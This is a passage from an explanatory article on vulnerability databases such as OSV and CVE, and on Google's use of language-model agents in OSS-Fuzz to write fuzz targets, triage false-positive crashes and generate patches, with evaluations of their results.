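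Lorentz was trying to repair the data automatically. He searched commit messages for the note that Git can add when a developer copies a commit, and found it in 6.3 million of them. This search misses any copy without the note. As of October 2025, he was still adapting SZZ, an algorithm that traces the lines changed by a fix back to the commits that last changed them, to find the commits that introduced bugs.

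OSV's maintainers had started their own programme to improve data quality in September 2024. Under the OSV standard, a good record should have an "introduced" value and preferably use "fixed" rather than "last_affected". Versions must exist in the package registry, and commits must exist in the named repository, not only in a copy of it. These checks should catch many plain errors. However, an "introduced" value of "0" appears to satisfy the standard, so the standard does not address Lorentz's first complaint about the ranges. It also applies to records only when they enter the database, and a separate document covers later decay.

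Missing records are harder for users to notice, because a scan that finds nothing looks reassuring. OSV had been dropping CVEs marked as disputed, which usually means that someone, often the software's maker, denies that the flaw is a vulnerability. In *Google's OSV Fix Just Added 500+ New Advisories*, Leitschuh (2025) described raising this longstanding problem again with the maintainers in August 2025. Their fix restored between 500 and 600 advisories.

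OSV also overlaps with the CVE system and depends on it for much of its data. In another talk at VulnCon 2025, a member of Google's open source security team argued that the CVE programme had not adapted to the rapid growth in vulnerabilities and that its data had worsened as a result, according to Conference Intel's summary, *Let's Talk About Fitness for Purpose*. Chang and Lewandowski presented OSV from the start as a complement to existing databases. Chang and Catlin later wrote that OSV's version ranges had directly influenced version 5.0 of the CVE format.

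OSV now imports CVEs in that format as well as from the NVD. When merging the two, it prioritizes explicit fix commits, according to OSV's *Faster, Cleaner CVE Data*. It leaves out CVEs for closed-source software and those without an identifiable code repository. This import can therefore miss an open-source flaw if its CVE lacks a usable repository link, although OSV may still get it from GitHub or another ecosystem's database.

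## How Chang's team used language models to write fuzz targets and judge crashes

OSS-Fuzz still had too few fuzz targets in August 2023, when Google estimated that the service covered only around 30% of an average project's code. The OSS-Fuzz team had by then spent several months testing whether a large language model could write more targets without a maintainer's help.

Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) divides a developer's work on a fuzz target into five steps, which the team automated in stages.

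| Step | When the team announced automating it |
|---|---|
| Draft a fuzz target | August 2023 |
| Fix compilation errors | August 2023 |
| Run it briefly and fix obvious mistakes | November 2024 |
| Run it for longer and triage the crashes | November 2024 |
| Fix the vulnerability | still in progress in November 2024 |

In January 2024 the team released its software, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, as open source. That release improved the drafting and compiling of fuzz targets but added no new step.

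Chang shares the credit for this work with several colleagues. *FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, credits the August 2023 post to Dongge Liu, Jonathan Metzman, Chang and Google's Open Source Security Team, and OSS-Fuzz-Gen to Liu, Chang, Metzman, Martin Sablotny and Mihai Maruseac. Chang, Liu and Metzman signed the November 2024 post, according to Hasnain's (2024) blog entry, also titled *Leveling Up Fuzzing*.

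### Writing and repairing a fuzz target

In the first version, Fuzz Introspector identified a promising part of a project that the existing fuzz targets barely tested. The team's software put that code into a prompt, and the model wrote a fuzz target for it. The software then ran the target and measured any change in code coverage. If the target did not compile, the software sent the errors back to the model and prompted it for a new version.

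At first none of the generated code compiled. After the team reworked its prompts several times, coverage rose by 1.5 to 31 percentage points in the projects it tried. The best result was for tinyxml2, a small XML library, where coverage rose from 38% to 69%. The team estimated that a person would have needed at least a day to do the same, and several years to do it for every project in OSS-Fuzz. One generated fuzz target also found CVE-2022-3602, an OpenSSL flaw in code that fuzzing had not previously reached. The flaw was already public, so the result showed only that the method could find bugs of this kind.

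Google reported that by January 2024 the team had tried the method on more than 300 C and C++ projects and increased coverage in 160 of them, by up to 29%. For many others it could not get a single working fuzz target, partly because models tend to make up details about a library that are missing from the prompt. The team therefore indexed the projects in OSS-Fuzz so that each prompt could include type definitions, existing unit tests and code that calls the function to be fuzzed. One published prompt, for a function that decodes base64 text, contains the function's full source and the functions that refer to it.

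The model still made mistakes, but the compiler caught many of them. In a fuzz target for a web server library, the model used a type called `MultiPartFile`, which the library did not have. The compiler reported the missing name along with several other errors, and the model fixed them.

Some mistakes appear only when the fuzz target runs. One target for the database SQLite tried to open a piece of stored data in a table that did not exist, and crashed on a null pointer. A crash within moments of starting usually means the fuzz target is wrong. The model corrected this target by adding a command to create the table first.

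### What the new fuzz targets found

In November 2024 Chang, Liu and Metzman reported coverage gains in 272 projects and over 370,000 newly covered lines of code. The largest relative gain was in one project, from 77 covered lines to 5,434. The new fuzz targets had exposed 26 new vulnerabilities, fewer than one for every ten projects with better coverage, in projects that OSS-Fuzz had already tested for hundreds of thousands of hours. The team thought its results probably included more vulnerabilities that nobody had yet confirmed.

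The best known of the 26 is CVE-2024-9143, in OpenSSL. The team believed it had been there for about two decades and that no existing human-written fuzz target could have found it. The flaw is in low-level functions for a type of elliptic curve. Programs that call these functions can supply the polynomial that defines the curve's underlying field, and an invalid polynomial can make OpenSSL read or write outside an array.

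OpenSSL (2024) rated the severity as low. The protocols it knew of either accept only standard named curves or use an encoding that cannot express the harmful values, so few programs, if any, were likely to be vulnerable. It could not easily rule out an attacker running code through the flaw, but it did not consider the problem urgent enough for a special release. OpenSSL credits OSS-Fuzz-Gen with reporting the flaw on 16 September 2024. Viktor Dukhovni wrote the fix, which OpenSSL published a month later. The discovery is good evidence that generated fuzz targets can find bugs in very well-tested software, but much weaker evidence that they prevented serious harm.

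A bug in cJSON, a widely used library for the JSON data format, shows why code that fuzzing already covers may need more fuzz targets. A person had already written a fuzz target for the function, but a generated one found a new vulnerability there. Line coverage records that a line has run, but the line may behave differently when the calling program chooses other options or has left the library in another state. Two fuzz targets can therefore run the same lines and find different bugs. The OSS-Fuzz-Gen project page, in a copy of Google's early documentation, lists the cJSON bug as a read outside a block of memory.

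### Why testing inner functions causes false positive crashes

By 2025 OSS-Fuzz-Gen consisted of four agents, each a language model with its own instructions and tools:

- The prototyper writes the first fuzz target and compiles it.
- The enhancer revises the fuzz target after each run.
- The coverage analyzer reads the coverage report and suggests how to reach more code.
- The crash analyzer uses a debugger to decide whether the project or the fuzz target caused a crash.

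The cycle of running and revising ends when the system finds what it judges to be a real bug, when coverage stops growing, or after a fixed number of rounds.

The crash analyzer's job is hard because a faulty fuzz target can cause a crash that looks like a bug in the library. The November 2024 post gives an example from snappy, Google's compression library. The fuzz target built a list of pointers to chunks of data, but freed each chunk before passing the list to snappy. When snappy followed the pointers, AddressSanitizer stopped the program for reading freed memory. The top of the stack trace showed snappy's code, so anyone who looked only there would have blamed the library. The team gave a language model the crash report, the fuzz target and the relevant snappy code, and it correctly identified the fuzz target as the cause.

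Other false positive crashes come from the choice of function. Most projects in OSS-Fuzz already have fuzz targets for their public functions, so OSS-Fuzz-Gen looks for functions with little coverage, which are often deep inside the program. Such a function may rely on the code that calls it to check the input and prepare the data.

LibRaw, a library that reads photographs in cameras' raw formats, has an internal function, `crxDecodePlane`. It takes a pointer and assumes it points to a complete `CrxImage` object, which itself contains pointers to other data. A fuzz target that Amusuo and colleagues reproduce instead gives the function up to 2,048 random bytes. The function reads past the end if there are too few bytes, and otherwise will probably use some of them as a memory address and crash. Neither crash is a bug if every real caller builds the object properly.

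This approach can save a lot of time, because a fuzzer that starts from a public function may take very long to produce an input that passes every earlier check. But each false positive crash takes somebody's time, and volunteers who received many of them would be less willing to read the next report.

### Two ways to reduce false positive crashes

*FalseCrashReducer*, a paper by researchers at Purdue University and Google, measured the problem between July and September 2025. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to test 1,555 functions from 336 projects, with ten attempts for each function. The standard system produced 5,080 crashes and marked about 70% of them as false positives. When the researchers added their first remedy, it produced 4,835 crashes and again marked about 70% as false. The system assigned these labels itself, so the true share could be higher or lower.

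The first remedy is a new agent that studies a function and its callers before anyone writes a fuzz target, then lists the rules for calling the function correctly. For `crxDecodePlane`, the rules include supplying a valid `CrxImage` and calling a particular setup function first. The researchers divided the 1,555 functions into three groups, and crashes fell by only 2.6%, 8.1% and 4.3%, with almost no loss of coverage. Total crashes fell by 4.8%. The researchers report a total reduction of 15%, which is the sum of the three groups' percentages.

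The fuzz targets improved more. About 63% followed every rule when the model had the list, compared with 39% when it did not, although Gemini did the checking and the researchers reviewed only five functions by hand. The researchers examined 20 of the remaining crashes to see why there were still so many. Twelve had started in functions other than the one under test, and the agent had written no rules for those functions. Four more were deeper in the code. In one case, the coverage analyzer had suggested a change that broke a rule.

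Stricter rules could prevent more false positive crashes, but they could also stop the fuzzer from trying inputs that reveal real bugs. The second remedy therefore applies only after a crash. When the crash analyzer attributes a crash to the project, another agent checks the function's callers to see whether the crash could happen when the program starts from a normal entry point.

It rejected one crash in FlexBuffers, a data format library, for this reason. The function `GetRoot` reads the last two bytes of a buffer without checking that there are two, so a one-byte buffer crashes it. However, the project's command-line tool first calls a verification function that rejects anything shorter than three bytes.

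This second check removed 57.3%, 65.2% and 61.2% of the reported crashes in the three groups, which would otherwise have gone to a person. The paper's introduction gives the range as 57.3–61.3%, which leaves out the 65.2% result.

Some of those crashes may have been real bugs. The researchers reviewed 20 of the agent's analyses and found ten reliable, four of which concerned real bugs. The other ten were unreliable mostly because the crash analyzer had given the agent a poor explanation of the cause. In another test, the agent judged 200 crashes three times each and gave the same verdict every time for 68% of them, calling 130 false and six real. The paper treats consistency as a sign of accuracy, but a model can make the same mistake three times. The reduction in reports is well established, but there is no count of the real bugs that the agent rejected.

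The definition of a real bug adds to the uncertainty. In one case, the agent first accepted a crash because three public functions could trigger it, then rejected it on another run because the project itself used those functions correctly. For a library, the first answer is often more useful because the developers can't control how other programs call their code. Similarly, an agent that assumed callers would use only standard curves might have discarded CVE-2024-9143, which OpenSSL considered worth fixing.

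Model fees were not much of an obstacle. Generating and refining one fuzz target cost about $0.94, including both new agents, and fees averaged $43.50 per project. By the time of the paper, OSS-Fuzz-Gen had found 30 previously unknown bugs and vulnerabilities, only four more than the 26 vulnerabilities announced in November 2024, though the count of 30 may not have been up to date.

Other researchers have run into the same difficulty. HarnessAgent, the system in *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025), found 15 real bugs but produced 43 false crashes, many because it called internal functions before the library was in the right state. *FuzzAgent* (2026) reports that, after automatic triage, about 20% of its system's crashes were false positives, compared with 94% to more than 99% for three other systems. Its developers reported 102 bugs, and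 maintainers have acknowledged or fixed 90 of them. These rates can't be compared directly with those for OSS-Fuzz-Gen, because the systems tested different code, but they suggest that automatic triage can become much more accurate. Even so, FuzzAgent sometimes missed a rule in a library's documentation and attributed the fuzz target's mistake to the library.

### From crashes to patches

Chang, Liu and Metzman wanted to improve triage until they were "confident about not requiring human review", so that OSS-Fuzz could report new vulnerabilities automatically. They also planned to build OSS-Fuzz-Gen into OSS-Fuzz and to have a language model suggest a patch for each vulnerability. The 2023 post had already set the goal of generating new fuzz targets continuously with no manual work.

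Work on patches had begun separately. In January 2024, Google described an experiment that used a language model to propose fixes, then tested them and chose the best for a person to review. This resolved 15% of the bugs attempted. That June, the OSS-Fuzz and Security Engineering teams tried a method that did not use a language model while helping to prepare a contest for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The method finds the commit that introduced a bug, then removes parts of that commit until the crash stops and the project's tests still pass. Google (2024) called this a "rather brute force approach" and expected it to fail on more complicated fixes.

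Chang also co-wrote a larger study of patching, *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), with Liu, Abhishek Arya and researchers at the National University of Singapore. They adapted an existing coding agent to work from crashes. A sanitizer's report gives little information about why a program failed, so their version, CodeRover-S, runs the crashing input and records which functions call one another. The model uses this record to find the faulty code and write a patch. CodeRover-S runs the same input again after patching and has the model write another patch if the program still crashes.

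It stopped the crash in 52.4% of 588 real vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz. As with ClusterFuzz's daily re-test, a patch can pass this check without fixing the cause, so the share of vulnerabilities actually fixed may be lower. The study also found that a patch could closely resemble the developer's and still fail to stop the crash. Many earlier evaluations had scored patches by that resemblance, so their results are weaker evidence of whether the patches worked.

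OSS-Fuzz began attaching patches to its reports in July 2026. Kilian and Ingram announced that OSS-Fuzz would send crash details and source code to CodeMender, an agent from Google DeepMind that looks for the cause, writes a fix and tests it. The service covers only memory errors in C and C++ projects. It does not send patches to projects that restrict AI-written code, and any project can opt out.

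By then, OSS-Fuzz had added the patching that Chang and his colleagues had planned, but Google engineers still reviewed each proposed patch, a step Kilian and Ingram described as temporary for the beta phase. It is unclear from the announcement whether crashes from newly generated fuzz targets could reach maintainers without a person checking them first. Maintainers also still had to look after their fuzz targets, so OSS-Fuzz had not yet reached the 2023 goal of no manual work.

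Google had good reason to be careful. In October 2026 it suspended most of the bug bounty for its own open-source software until 2027 because the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. Those submissions did not necessarily come from fuzzing, but Amusuo and colleagues had warned a year earlier that automatically generated fuzz targets could add to the false reports bounty programmes receive.

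### Whether fuzzing still matters

OSS-Fuzz-Gen uses a language model to prepare the test and leaves the search for a crashing input to a fuzzer. Newer systems can work without a fuzzer by having the model read the code, look for a mistake and write an input to prove it. Kilian and Ingram argued that fuzzing was still needed because such systems often report false positives and cost too much to run continuously on large projects. They put the false positive rate of OSS-Fuzz at nearly zero. The near-zero rate is hard to reconcile with the 70% for OSS-Fuzz-Gen unless it refers to fuzz targets that people have already checked.

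Groß's comparison on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, is a more direct test. The fuzzer, Fuzzilli, was built for JavaScript engines and usually starts testing new code within a few hours. The language-model system, Big Sleep, reviews new commits once a day. Both send their findings through ClusterFuzz.

The result depends heavily on which reports are counted. From April to September 2026, Big Sleep filed 441 reports and Fuzzilli filed 316. Of these, 95 of Big Sleep's and 178 of Fuzzilli's were classed as vulnerabilities, but many of Fuzzilli's reports were duplicates that ClusterFuzz had failed to recognise. Groß therefore counted only vulnerabilities that led to at least one code fix and that developers had not marked as duplicates or intended behaviour. This left 45 for Big Sleep and 37 for Fuzzilli.

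The observed overlap of 25% is probably too low, since developers may fix a bug one system found before the other can find it. The higher estimate, roughly 60%, comes from testing whether each system could in principle find vulnerabilities reported since 2023. Groß recommended using both systems.

V8 is unusual because it has a specialised fuzzer and gets far more testing than most open-source projects. A typical OSS-Fuzz project has weaker fuzz targets, so a model that reads the code might have a larger advantage there. The comparison also does not settle the argument about cost, because Google had not tuned either system to find bugs as cheaply as possible.
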